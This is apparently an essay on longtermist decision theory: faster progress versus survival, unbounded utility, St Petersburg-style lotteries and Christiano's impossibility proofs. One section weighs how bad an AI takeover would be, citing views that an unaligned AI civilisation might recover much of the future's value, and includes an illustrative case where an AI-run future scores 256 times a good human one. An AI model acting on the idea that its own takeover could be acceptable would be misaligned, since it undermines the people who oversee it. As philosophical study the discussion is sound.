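Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on man-made risks. They start with a model in which the chance of catastrophe in a given year depends only on the current level of technology. If the yearly risks add up to X, the chance of long-run survival is e^(−X). Suppose we must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years, with a risk of 0.1% a year, and are safe afterwards. Then X is 0.1 and we have a 90.5% chance of getting through. If we go twice as fast, we spend only 50 years in danger and the chance rises to 95.1%. If we stop halfway because the next technology looks frightening, we face a risk of 0.1% a year forever. After 10,000 years, our chance of having survived is about one in 22,000.

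Brief accelerations can't reduce the chance of survival in this model. If the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough, they shorten the dangerous period, and if it doesn't, catastrophe is certain with or without them.

This seems to contradict Ord's example of the deadly invention because the two make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, it comes from spending time at a given level of technology, as when two countries point nuclear weapons at each other year after year. In Ord's example, it comes from reaching the next level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss that possibility. If every new technology has a fixed chance of destroying us, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, going faster makes the pulls come sooner but doesn't change their number, though stopping would help.

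On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, the yearly risk eventually falls because people get richer. In their main model, technology raises both potential consumption and the risk of catastrophe, and a government decides how much consumption to give up for safety. A poor society gives up less because its people need the consumption and have less to lose. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival is worth more because life is better, so the government spends more on safety. Risk therefore first rises with technology and then falls.

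This only works if the utility of consumption flattens out quickly enough to have an upper limit. If utility is logarithmic, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, the government keeps reducing the risk, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Their illustrative numbers give a current risk of 0.1% a year, economic growth of 2% a year and a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's billion-year future, this is worth about 7 million years at full size, while arriving ten years sooner is worth only ten. I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.7, since they picked some of the numbers to make a clear graph and assumed a government that always responds in the best possible way. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be worth about 7,000 years. For anyone who cares about the long run, faster progress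 therefore matters mainly through its effect on the chance of survival.

That effect can also be negative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. The risk in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of time, the yearly risks add up to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Something like this could happen if laws and international agreements take decades to negotiate, however quickly technology develops. Their results for progress as a whole also don't show whether we should speed up one particular technology.

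Aschenbrenner (2020) presented the first version of the model in *Existential risk and growth* and found that faster growth during the dangerous period increases risk at first but improves the chance of survival in the long run. In the most recent version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises total risk, and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

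### A future of finite size

A gain of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of survival is meaningful by itself, but to compare it with ten extra years we had to multiply it by the size of the future. We used a billion years, Alice and Bob used 100 billion, and Bostrom used one supercluster. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that our actions might affect infinitely many people, but sets that possibility aside.

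We don't need to know the exact size. The expected size will do, provided that it is finite.

Ord's framework covers only futures of finite length, but he points out that if we are uncertain about the length, its expected value can still be infinite. Suppose the chance that humanity lasts more than t years is 1/t. It then has a 1/2 chance of lasting more than 2 years, a 1/4 chance of lasting more than 4, a 1/8 chance of lasting more than 8, and so on. Humanity is certain to end, but its expected lifespan is infinite, just as the expected payout of the St Petersburg lottery is infinite.

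## Why does the estimate break down when far larger futures are possible?

Ord's odds were only an example, and a sceptic could reply that the chance of a very long future probably falls faster. Christiano gave a reason to take such odds seriously in a 2022 online exchange with Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Christiano pointed out that the future could be vastly larger than we would otherwise estimate in several ways, none of them very unlikely. If value is linear in population, the largest of these futures outweighs all the others together, and there always seems to be a larger one.

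His argument doesn't require an infinite future. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. They suggest that this might lead us to give up additivity (a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts), impartiality (welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs) or risk neutrality (we should rank options by expected value). But someone who is sure that every possible future is finite can face the same problem, as Ord's example shows.

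### How the future could be far larger

The default estimate for comparison uses Bostrom's larger figure of 10^36 lives for every year that minds running on computers fill the supercluster. If they filled it for 100 trillion years, there would be 10^50 lives. Christiano listed four ways the true number could be much greater and gave a rough probability for each.

Civilisation might last far longer than its fuel supply suggests. Ordinary computers use up energy whenever they erase information, and the universe has a limited supply of useful energy. A reversible computer erases nothing, so in principle it can run on almost no energy. Christiano thought there was at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could survive for an extraordinarily long time by using such computers, in which case the number of happy lives would be more than 10^100 times what he would otherwise expect.

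A civilisation like this might also get exponential returns from the resources it collects early on, while there are still stars and gas to collect. Christiano didn't say how, but reversible computers might make this possible. A reversible computer repeats itself once it returns to an earlier state. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so it might also double the number of different lives the computer can support. Christiano gave exponential returns a probability of perhaps 1%. He then asked whether this chance makes settling space faster improve the future by about 1% or about 100%, since the futures in which speed matters so much are also the largest.

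The universe might be exponentially larger than the part we can reach, with civilisations like ours in much of the rest. Christiano gave this a 20% probability. This scenario is more likely than the long-lived civilisation scenario and implies more total welfare. It also reverses the practical conclusion, because an ordinary civilisation in a vast universe still has more to gain from avoiding extinction than from faster progress.

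Finally, Christiano gave a 5% chance that every possible combination of physical constants exists somewhere in the universe. These constants are numbers in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, that nobody can derive from anything deeper, such as particle masses. This would multiply the population by another factor of about 10^100, and it could be true alongside any of the other possibilities.

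Christiano thought the probability of the enormous population in the last case might be only 1% if the Standard Model turned out to have no unexplained constants. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that physicists will or won't explain the constants. The enormous population is five times as likely if they don't, so she should give five times as much weight to plans that pay off only if the constants stay unexplained. She would act as if the probability of that were 83%, although she has no evidence about physics that favours either side.

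Christiano then asked why we should stop at one of these possibilities. If there is a 20% chance that the universe is vast and an independent 5% chance that civilisations are long-lived, there is a 1% chance of both. The extra factor of 10^100 easily makes up for the lower probability. We could also make one possibility bigger. Once we accept that there may be 10^100 times as many people as we thought, 10^1000 times as many doesn't seem much harder to believe. If that step halves the probability, it still multiplies the expected population by about 10^900.

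Christiano mentioned universes with a population of 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing more than seven trillion threes. Such universes seemed to him only about 2^1000 (or 10^301) times less likely than our own. To keep one from dominating the expected population, we would need to give it a probability of roughly one in 3↑↑↑3, and he had never heard anyone seriously argue for being that confident that the world isn't giant. *On infinite ethics* describes a similar problem for views that give less weight to people who are harder to specify. However fast the weights shrink, utility can grow just as fast, so the total is still infinite.

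Christiano thought his actual beliefs about the number of happy people already had the form of a St Petersburg lottery, so his worry did not depend on someone offering us one.

### Faster expansion or better odds of survival?

In a simplified example, action A speeds up the settlement of space by a year, and action B raises the chance that humanity survives by 0.1 percentage points. In most futures, action A increases the population by one part in 10^9, the proportion that an extra year adds to a civilisation lasting a billion years. If returns are exponential, the early start doubles the population.

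The table's probabilities for the three larger futures are Christiano's, and the default future gets the remaining 74%. We invented the populations and the effects of the two actions for illustration. We assume that humanity would probably survive anyway, so that we can ignore the chance of extinction when working out the gain from A.

| Possible future | Probability | Lives | Expected lives gained from A | Expected lives gained from B | Better action so far |
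|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 74% | 10^50 | 7.4 × 10^40 | 7.4 × 10^46 | B, by a factor of 10^6 |
| Long-lived | 5% | 10^150 | 5 × 10^139 | 5 × 10^145 | B, by a factor of 10^6 |
| Exponential returns | 1% | 10^250 | 10^248 | 10^245 | A, by a factor of 1,000 |
| Vast | 20% | 10^350 | 2 × 10^340 | 2 × 10^346 | B, by a factor of 10^6 |

Each entry in the last column compares the total gains of A and B from its row and all the rows above it. Someone who considers only the default future should choose B, and adding the long-lived future doesn't change this. Adding a 1% chance of exponential returns makes A a thousand times as good as B, but then adding the vast universe makes B a million times as good as A.

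Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the universe is vast and allows exponential returns, with 10^450 lives. (We can take the 0.1% from the vast row.) The expected gain is then 10^447 lives for A and 10^444 for B, so A is better again.

Christiano's probabilities were quick guesses, but more careful ones wouldn't help much. If we leave out the vast universes, A has the higher expected value unless we think the chance of exponential returns is below about 5 in 10^105. Nobody could defend that much confidence about the far future of technology. Changing the 1% to 0.0001% would make A's expected gain 10,000 times smaller, but A would still be about a thousand times as good as B.

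### Would a cut-off help?

We could refuse to consider futures above a certain size. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the limit.

| We ignore futures with more than | Better action |
|---|---|
| 10^100 lives | B |
| 10^200 lives | B |
| 10^300 lives | A |
| 10^400 lives | B |
| 10^500 lives | A |

It is hard to justify one of these limits over another. A person who chooses 10^300 has to say that a future with 10^299 happy lives is extraordinarily valuable and that one with 10^301 doesn't matter. They could instead count the larger future as if it had 10^300 lives, but that would cap utility, which is a different proposal. Ignoring improbable futures wouldn't help either, unless the probability cutoff were quite high, because the futures in the original table all have probabilities of at least 1%.

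If the list of possible futures were finite, expected utility would give a definite answer, even if that answer came almost entirely from the largest one. We might dislike letting a 0.1% possibility determine what we do, but there would be nothing incoherent about it. The more serious problem is that the list seems to have no end. After each row of the table, and then the extra one, A's expected gain minus B's is about

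−7 × 10^46, −5 × 10^145, +10^248, −2 × 10^346, +10^447, …

If this pattern continues, the difference between A and B never converges. As in the Pasadena game, the gains and losses are both infinite, so the expected difference is undefined. The pattern could continue because we can always imagine a larger universe, with or without exponential returns.

A is better than B in any future where it increases the population by more than 0.1%, and worse where the increase is smaller. If speed had a small effect in every future beyond a certain size, B would be better at every high enough cut-off and we could reasonably choose it. But nobody has shown that the same action is better in all sufficiently large futures, and Christiano's examples suggest that it isn't.

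Soares and Christiano both found it reasonable to keep our options open, try to work out what is going on and stay sane. In the example, this seems to favour B, since a civilisation that survives can decide later what to do. Christiano thought that expected utility supports this advice if utilities are very large but bounded, because we can usually do best by raising the chance of an outcome close to the maximum. If utility is unbounded, there is no maximum. For any future we hope to make more likely, there is a much larger one in which some other action might do more good, so we can't derive the advice from expected utility.

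### Comparing universes in pairs

Christiano compared this situation to rearranging the prizes of a St Petersburg lottery. If we match every universe with one that is identical except that its civilisations are long-lived, we conclude that the long-lived universes matter most. If we match every universe with a vaster version of itself, we conclude that the vast ones matter most. If we match the long-lived universes with vast ones, we conclude that we can ignore the long-lived ones.

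With a finite list, there is no real conflict, because we can add up every universe's contribution and see which is largest. But suppose the list is infinite. Long-lived universes have 10^150 lives, 10^350 lives, 10^550 lives and so on, while vast ones have 10^250, 10^450, 10^650 and so on. Each universe is half as likely as the next smaller one of either kind. If we pair each long-lived universe with the next vast one, the vast one has half the probability but 10^100 times as many lives, so the long-lived universes seem negligible. If we instead pair each vast universe with the next long-lived one, which leaves only the smallest universe without a partner, the vast universes seem negligible.

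Someone who already prefers faster expansion can choose a pairing that supports it, and an opponent can choose one that supports caution, without either of them changing the probabilities or the populations. Christiano remarked that whenever he had seen someone use unbounded utility to answer a substantive question, they could have reached the opposite conclusion by reasoning that looked just as good.

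### Can we ignore places we can't reach?

Soares objected to including the vast universe at all, because he thought places we can't affect shouldn't influence what we do. He said the same about universes with other physical constants.

This objection is correct if our choice doesn't affect what happens there. Suppose a vast universe contains 10^350 lives, but only 10^50 of them depend on whether we choose A or B. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and the other lives go the same way under either choice, so we can subtract their welfare from both sides before comparing the actions. There is no dispute about how to pair the outcomes, because we are comparing A and B in the same universe, with the same distant people.

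The vast universe then counts as another default future. The default row has a probability of 94% and the largest remaining row is the one with exponential returns, so A is better by a factor of 1,000. Soares's objection has changed the answer but hasn't made it more stable, because the long-lived civilisation and the one with exponential returns are both within reach. A long-lived civilisation with 10^1000 lives would make B better again, and a still larger one with exponential returns would make A better.

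Distant lives don't cancel if the people there make choices that are correlated with ours. A vast enough universe may contain civilisations that face our choice and reason about it exactly as we do. If we choose B, so do they, although neither choice affects the other. Their choices are irrelevant to ours under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about. Evidential decision theory counts everything that our choice would give us reason to expect, including their choices, so it implies that we should choose as if we were choosing for all of them.

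Suppose the vast universe contains 10^300 civilisations, each with 10^50 potential lives, and only one in 10^50 of them decides as we do. Our choice is still linked to the fate of 10^300 lives. B gains about 2 × 10^296 of them in expectation, while A gains 10^248 from exponential returns. B is again the better choice, even for someone who has only one-in-a-million confidence in evidential decision theory and weights the two theories accordingly. Soares made an exception of his own for places whose inhabitants are thinking about us in particular.

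Christiano pointed out that correlated choices make even trivial decisions important. If one person's decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, then there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations making correlated decisions about what to have for lunch. Likewise, the vast case includes a great many ordinary civilisations, each with the same reasons to avoid extinction, so A and B rank in the same order in the vast row of the table as in the default row.

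The losses from mistakes grow too. Suppose a huge universe contains one civilisation that controls everyone's future, and a huge number that wrongly believe they do. If they all reason alike, the mistaken ones' sacrifices could add up to as much as the real one gains. Christiano thought this might stop us from devoting everything to the chance that we are the exception, unless we have ordinary evidence that we are. But we would still need to decide how much more to care about a large universe than a small one.

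### Could physics set a limit?

Soares also doubted that physics allows the numbers to grow without limit. A reversible computer still makes errors, and correcting them uses energy, so there must be some limit on how long it can run. He accepted that 10^1000 might be possible, but expected the chances to drop sharply at some point. He noticed that nature often seems to contain something unlimited, most of which we can't use. Most of an infinite space would be out of reach, and most of an endless future would come after the useful energy had gone. Perhaps this suggests that nothing real can involve the largest numbers.

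Such a limit would make every expected utility finite, but the estimate would be reliable only if we also knew where the limit was. Suppose the largest possible population is between 10^200 and 10^1000, with every whole power of ten in that range, including both ends, equally likely. The two highest possibilities have a combined probability of only 0.25%, yet they contribute 99% of the expected population. To choose between A and B, we would need to know which is better for a civilisation near the very top of the range. The Moscow game has the same problem on a smaller scale.

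Soares also replied that some of these possibilities may turn out not to make sense. He was comfortable giving probabilities to whether a shop has milk, but much less comfortable giving them to different mathematical laws of the universe. He didn't think this obliged him to give the strange possibilities a small probability and multiply it by an enormous utility. He could instead say that they didn't fit into his way of thinking at all, while admitting that he might change his mind.

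This is a reasonable response to the idea that every set of constants exists, but it is less convincing for long-lived civilisations. Soares agreed that whether reversible computers can support worthwhile lives after the stars have died is a question about the physical world, with enormous consequences for how much good the future could contain. He also said he would reconsider bounded utility if the calculation broke down without the cases he found suspicious, but he didn't think Christiano had shown this yet. That seems fair on the evidence they discussed. Christiano's reachable cases show that the estimate is extremely unstable, but it would be undefined only if there were no limit to how large a reachable future could be.

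Christiano didn't think a physical limit would completely remove the problem. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If he learns that there are no bananas, he can choose between the other two without contradiction. But he should still suspect that something is wrong with his preferences, because preferences based on how good the fruits are wouldn't form a circle. Likewise, if our views about large populations give contradictory answers in an imaginary universe, we have some reason to doubt them in this one, though Christiano didn't think that was enough reason to reject them.

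### Is this just a problem with paradoxes?

Christiano had also proved that unbounded utility conflicts with some basic principles about preferences. A commenter replied that this kind of result shouldn't impress us much, because St Petersburg lotteries are notorious for causing paradoxes and many theories have outlandish implications for them. The commenter compared these lotteries to problems involving populations of different sizes or infinite worlds, where every theory has strange implications, so showing that one theory has them gives us little reason to prefer another.

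The commenter suggested that principles we developed for simple cases may need adjusting for difficult ones. For example, it usually makes sense to prefer option A to option B if you would still prefer A however B turned out. But as Lin's wasted trip showed, this principle implies that an unresolved St Petersburg ticket is better than an identical one. Perhaps we should stop applying the principle to lotteries that are better than any of their possible results.

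Christiano answered that the theorems show an inconsistency, which is worse than a strange result. He also denied that these cases are peripheral, since they are overwhelmingly important on an ordinary utilitarian view, even before we consider anything exotic. He had lost faith in unbounded utility before he thought about impossibility theorems, when he tried to estimate the value of faster progress and how bad an AI takeover would be.

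His reply is strong because the commenter's solution would leave those questions unanswered. If we restrict expected utility to cases where the sums are well defined, it works perfectly for train journeys and insurance but can't compare A and B. Comparisons like that one are the reason many utilitarians became interested in the far future. Theories that have trouble with populations of different sizes usually still rank them, even if we don't like the ranking. Here, expected utility gives either no ranking or a different one for each cut-off. The commenter is right, though, that this doesn't show any particular alternative to be true, because a rival theory has to do better on the same cases.

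### How bad would an AI takeover be?

Christiano mentioned AI takeover in 2022 as a second question that he couldn't answer with utility linear in population, but he didn't work through it there. Takeover differs from extinction because an unaligned AI (one that isn't trying to do what the people responsible for it want) might build a civilisation of its own. The loss therefore depends on how good that civilisation would be compared with the one we would otherwise have had.

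In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano's best guess was that the AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and said that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If an empty universe is worth 0 and an aligned AI leads to a future worth 1, a good successor has to lead to a future worth more than 0.9.

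Christiano didn't think we should expect this of every AI. People who imagine our creations spreading across the galaxy and making their own kind of art are thinking of AI as our children. He thought we could just as well compare AI to the companies we create, and imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also warned that even if an AI's suffering matters, it doesn't follow that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

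But Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose we simulated a planet until it evolved a civilisation a little less advanced than ours, and then gave that civilisation control of the real world. It wouldn't be trying to do what we want, but if it arose in much the same way as we did, it's hard to see why its future would be worth far less than ours. He offered this as a thought experiment, not a practical plan.

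*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people underestimate such futures because they picture a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Even AIs with arbitrary goals might be conscious, and their lives might have value. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano was sceptical of hopes like this. He thought that if we don't value an AI getting what it wants, we shouldn't expect much value to appear as a side effect, since nobody would be trying to produce it. These views differ widely, but that alone wouldn't prevent us from comparing takeover with other risks.

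Suppose an AI-run civilisation would realise 25% of the value of a good future, whatever the size of the universe. A takeover would then always be 75% as bad as extinction. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point would be better than lowering the risk of extinction by 0.5 points, since 0.75 × 1 is more than 0.5. We wouldn't need to know how many people there could be. (We are assuming that a good future follows if we prevent either disaster.)

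The same problem arises if the share varies. In this second illustration, only the 25% in the default row comes from Christiano. Each gain is a percentage of the value of a good future in the same universe.

| Possible future | Value of the AI-run future compared with a good one | Gain from cutting takeover risk by 1 point | Gain from cutting extinction risk by 0.5 points | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
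| Default | 25% | 0.75% | 0.5% | Cut takeover risk |
| Long-lived | 60% | 0.4% | 0.5% | Cut extinction risk |
| Exponential returns | 256 times | −255% | 0.5% | Cut extinction risk |
| Vast | 25% | 0.75% | 0.5% | Cut takeover risk |

If these futures have the populations and probabilities given earlier, the largest one we consider again determines the answer. A modest difference in the share, such as 25% instead of 60%, is enough to change which risk we should work on.

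The figure of 256 comes from assuming that the AI expands faster than we would and its population doubles ten more times, giving 1,024 times as many lives. If each of those lives has 25% of the value of a human life, the AI's future is 256 times as good as a good human one. Anyone who took this figure seriously would have to conclude that preventing a takeover is terrible. The figure isn't a forecast, but if population can depend so strongly on speed, a takeover might not be bad even if each AI life has very little value.

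One reason Christiano gave for preferring an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that is probably a good successor, is that the aligned AI lets us keep our options open. If we later decided that the other AI's plans were better, we could adopt them. This would show that the AI-run future can't be worth more than a good human one only if we didn't lose much by waiting. With exponential returns, we could lose almost everything.

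The share could also be negative. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of minds that suffer, if that were the most efficient way to do its work. If takeover leads to immense happiness in some universes and immense suffering in others, with no limit on either, its expected value is undefined. We then can't say how bad takeover would be, or even whether it would be worse than extinction.

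## What did Christiano prove about unbounded utilities?

Christiano proved that if for every outcome there is a far better one, no ranking of all lotteries can meet a few very basic conditions. His proofs, which he published in two online posts in February 2022, start from a person's preferences between lotteries and show that some of those preferences contradict each other. Our estimates comparing faster progress with AI takeover or extinction failed because we were adding up infinitely many products of probability and utility, but Christiano's proofs never add up utilities. So we can't meet all of his conditions by keeping the same values and comparing the options in some other way.

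Christiano noted that his argument is extremely similar to one by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. When a reader pointed him to Russell and Isaacs's paper, he said it seemed better than his own post. But his proofs are short, and anyone who can add fractions can check them.

### A lottery that is better than itself

The first proof in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* uses three conditions.

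- Antisymmetry: if A is worse than B, then B is not worse than A. It follows that no lottery is worse than itself.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless list of outcomes X0, X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on. X0 is worse than X1, and every later outcome is worse than an even chance of X0 or the next outcome on the list.
- Dominance over mixtures: if two mixtures have the same probabilities, and every part of the first is worse than the matching part of the second, then the first mixture is worse than the second.

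The second condition means, roughly, that each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. Suppose X0 is a future with no people, X1 has 1 trillion happy lives, X2 has 3 trillion, X4 has 9 trillion, and the population keeps tripling. If value is linear in population, an even chance of 3 trillion lives or none is worth 1.5 trillion lives, which is better than 1 trillion for sure.

Now consider the lottery

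1/3 X0 + 1/3 X1 + 1/6 X2 + 1/12 X4 + 1/24 X8 + …

where each probability after the second is half the one before. We replace every prize with something better. X0 becomes X1. Each of the other prizes becomes an even chance of X0 or the next prize on the list.

| Prize | Probability before | What replaces it | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1/3 | X1 | 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … = 1/3 |
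| X1 | 1/3 | An even chance of X0 or X2 | 1/3, all of it from X0 |
| X2 | 1/6 | An even chance of X0 or X4 | 1/6, half of what X1 had |
| X4 | 1/12 | An even chance of X0 or X8 | 1/12, half of what X2 had |
| … | … | … | … |

Every part of the lottery has improved, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the first and last columns of probabilities are the same, so it is the same lottery. It is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids. (Christiano's own lottery begins 1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2, and he replaces X0 with an even chance of X0 or X1. The rest of the argument is identical.)

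Suppose the list of prizes is finite and stops at X4, which takes all the remaining probability, so that the four prizes have probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. X4 has no better replacement, so we keep it and replace the others as before. The probability of X0 falls from 1/3 to 1/4, while the probability of X4 rises from 1/6 to 1/4. With the tripling populations, this is a gain of 0.75 trillion lives on average.

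If the list stops at X1024 instead, a probability of 1 in 3,072 moves from X0 to the top prize, but that prize is so large that the expected gain is about 19 trillion lives. With ten more prizes, the probability that moves is about 1 in 3 million and the expected gain is over 1,000 trillion lives. As the list gets longer, the expected gain grows and the change in the odds shrinks. When the list has no end, the odds don't change at all, yet under dominance the exchange must still count as an improvement.

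One commenter objected that the proof rearranges an infinite series, which is unsafe unless the series converges. But Christiano rearranges only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1, so their series converges absolutely and has the same sum in any order. The concern does apply to the Pasadena game, where reordering the terms changes their sum.

### How little the first proof needs

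The proof doesn't assume that the person has a utility function, or that her preferences are complete (she can compare any two lotteries) or transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). The man from the last section whose preferences about fruit form a circle still meets the antisymmetry condition, so having circular preferences doesn't exempt him from the proof.

Earlier arguments depended more on numbers. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* argues that unbounded utility is incompatible with extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's account to infinite lotteries, because the expected utility of some of those lotteries doesn't converge. It rejects using a larger number system because their theorem gives every lottery a real number as its utility. Someone who favors hyperreal numbers could reply that the extended theory shouldn't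 require real ones. That reply doesn't work against Christiano's proof, because dominance and antisymmetry don't refer to numbers, and no value we give the lottery, however large, can be larger than itself.

Christiano also pointed out that each prize need not be more than twice as good as the last, and that 0.00001% better would do. Suppose each outcome is worse than a 99% chance of the next one and a 1% chance of X0. We start with probabilities of 1/101 for X0 and 1/101 for X1, and make each later prize 99% as likely as the one before. If we replace X0 with X1, and every other prize with its better gamble, the probabilities are again unchanged. So a person can be very reluctant to gamble and still face the contradiction, as long as she will always accept a slightly lower chance of success for a good enough prize. She can avoid it only by being timid, which here means refusing such trades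 beyond some point.

But the proof does require an infinite list of outcomes. Christiano described a person who cares about only three: extinction, an ordinary future and heaven. She always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of heaven, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the higher chance of an ordinary future. She would give up an ordinary future for any chance of heaven, even one in a trillion. We might well call her utilities unbounded, yet she never violates dominance or antisymmetry.

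She is consistent because nothing is better than heaven, so the proof cannot replace heaven with a smaller chance of something better. She does violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, since no mixture of extinction and heaven is exactly as good to her as an ordinary future. The proof does apply to someone who values population linearly, because for every population there is a larger one that they would accept at half the odds.

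### Are all infinitely good lotteries equal?

A defender of expected utility can reply to the first proof that the lottery's expected utility is infinite both before and after the exchange, so the exchange doesn't improve it. On this view, the dominance condition is too strong, because improving every part of a mixture guarantees only that the whole doesn't get worse.

Christiano's second post shows the drawbacks of this reply. It uses a weaker version of dominance that the expected utility theorist can accept: if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the whole is at least as good. The post also assumes transitivity and a condition about intermediate mixtures, which says that if A is worse than B, any mixture that gives both a positive probability is better than A and worse than B. For example, a policy that is better than extinction is also better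 than a 75% chance of that policy and a 25% chance of extinction.

Christiano described an informal version of the conflict when discussing his proofs. Suppose a government holds a St Petersburg ticket whose prizes are populations, and learns that it has won 16 trillion happy lives. Someone then offers to exchange this prize for a coin toss that gives the government a new ticket on heads and causes extinction on tails. Half a chance of a St Petersburg lottery still has infinite expected value, so the government accepts. It would have accepted whatever number it had seen, so it might as well agree to the exchange before looking. By its own standards, then, adding a 50% risk of extinction makes the original ticket no worse.

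This version relies on the judgement that a St Petersburg ticket is better than any of its prizes. The formal proof gets by without it. Let

L = 1/3 X0 + 2/9 X1 + 4/27 X2 + 8/81 X4 + …

where each probability is two thirds of the one before. The prizes are the same as in the first proof. We now make L worse, or at least no better, in two steps.

First we replace X1 with X0. The probability of X0 rises to 5/9, and X1 disappears.

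Then we pair each remaining prize with an equal probability of X0. The 4/27 chance of X2 and a 4/27 chance of X0 together make an 8/27 chance of a fair coin toss between X2 and X0. That coin toss is better than X1, so we replace it with X1. In the same way, we pair the 8/81 chance of X4 with an 8/81 chance of X0 and replace them with a 16/81 chance of X2. Doing this for every remaining prize uses up 4/27 + 8/81 + 16/243 + … = 4/9 of the probability of X0, which leaves 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. We call the resulting lottery M.

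| Prize | Probability in L | After the first step | Probability in M | Three quarters of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| X1 | 2/9 | 0 | 8/27 | 2/9 |
| X2 | 4/27 | 4/27 | 16/81 | 4/27 |
| X4 | 8/81 | 8/81 | 32/243 | 8/81 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

Neither step replaced anything with something better, so weak dominance and transitivity imply that L is at least as good as M. The last column, which shows three quarters of each probability in M, matches the column for L for every prize except X0, where L has 1/3 and the last column has 1/12. The difference is 1/4, so L is a lottery with a 3/4 chance of playing M and a 1/4 chance of getting X0.

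If M is better than X0, the condition on intermediate mixtures makes L worse than M, which is a contradiction. It would be very odd if M weren't better than X0, since it gives an 8/9 chance of something better and otherwise gives X0. Christiano derived that M is better from the other conditions with some more arithmetic. The derivation is easier if we add the natural assumption that X1 is no better than any later prize. The part of M that doesn't give X0 is then a mixture of prizes at least as good as X1, so by weak dominance it is at least as good as X1 and therefore better than X0. Mixing in a 1/9 chance of X0 gives M, which is still better than X0.

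The probabilities in L have to fall more slowly than they did in the first proof. When we replace a pair with the prize one place earlier on the list, that prize becomes twice as likely as the later one was. If each probability were half the one before, this would only restore the original probabilities. Because each is two thirds of the one before, every prize from X1 onwards is 4/3 as likely in M as in L, although each step seemed to make things worse or leave them as they were.

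If X0 is extinction, L is M with an added 25% chance that everyone dies. A person with unbounded utility must either say that L is worse than M, and so reject weak dominance or transitivity, or say that the added risk does no harm. The expected utility theorist says the latter, which is the same mistake as treating a 99% chance of the St Petersburg lottery and a 1% chance of it as equally good. Christiano acknowledged that many theories have this implication for infinitely good prospects. He found it unappealing enough to reject those theories, but left readers to decide for themselves. Nobody who cares about the size of the future should be indifferent to a one-in-four chance of losing all of it, and it is hard to see how a policy-maker could be.

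### Unlimited gains and unlimited losses

Someone who does accept ties between infinitely good lotteries can keep weak dominance and transitivity, but only if there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be. If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, Christiano's symmetric result shows that even weaker premises lead to a contradiction. This result applies to the AI takeover that might fill the universe with either happiness or suffering.

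The proof no longer needs the condition on intermediate mixtures. It keeps transitivity, and it uses dominance only to compare a mixture with a sure outcome X. If every part of the mixture is at least as good as X, so is the mixture, and if every part is at most as good as X, so is the mixture. The condition on utilities is that a large enough loss can offset any gain, and a large enough gain can offset any loss. For any outcome X and any outcome better than X, there is a third outcome so bad that a 2/3 chance of the better one and a 1/3 chance of the bad one is no better than X. Likewise, a 1/3 chance of a good enough outcome makes up for a 2/3 chance of any bad one.

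We can measure the outcomes in trillions of happy lives, using negative numbers for equally miserable lives. X0 is worth 0 and X1 is worth 1. Christiano constructs a lottery whose prizes are worth 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Value of prize | Probability | Probability × value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1/4 | −0.5 | 0 |
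| 7 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| −14 | 1/16 | −0.875 | 0 |
| 31 | 1/32 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| −62 | 1/64 | −0.969 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |

Suppose we group the prizes as (1, −2), (7, −14), (31, −62) and so on. Within each group, the first prize is twice as likely as the second, so the first group is a lottery with a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −2, which is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. The second group is worth 2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 14 = 0, and every other group is also worth 0. The whole lottery is a mixture of these groups, and none of them is better than X0, so the lottery is no better than X0.

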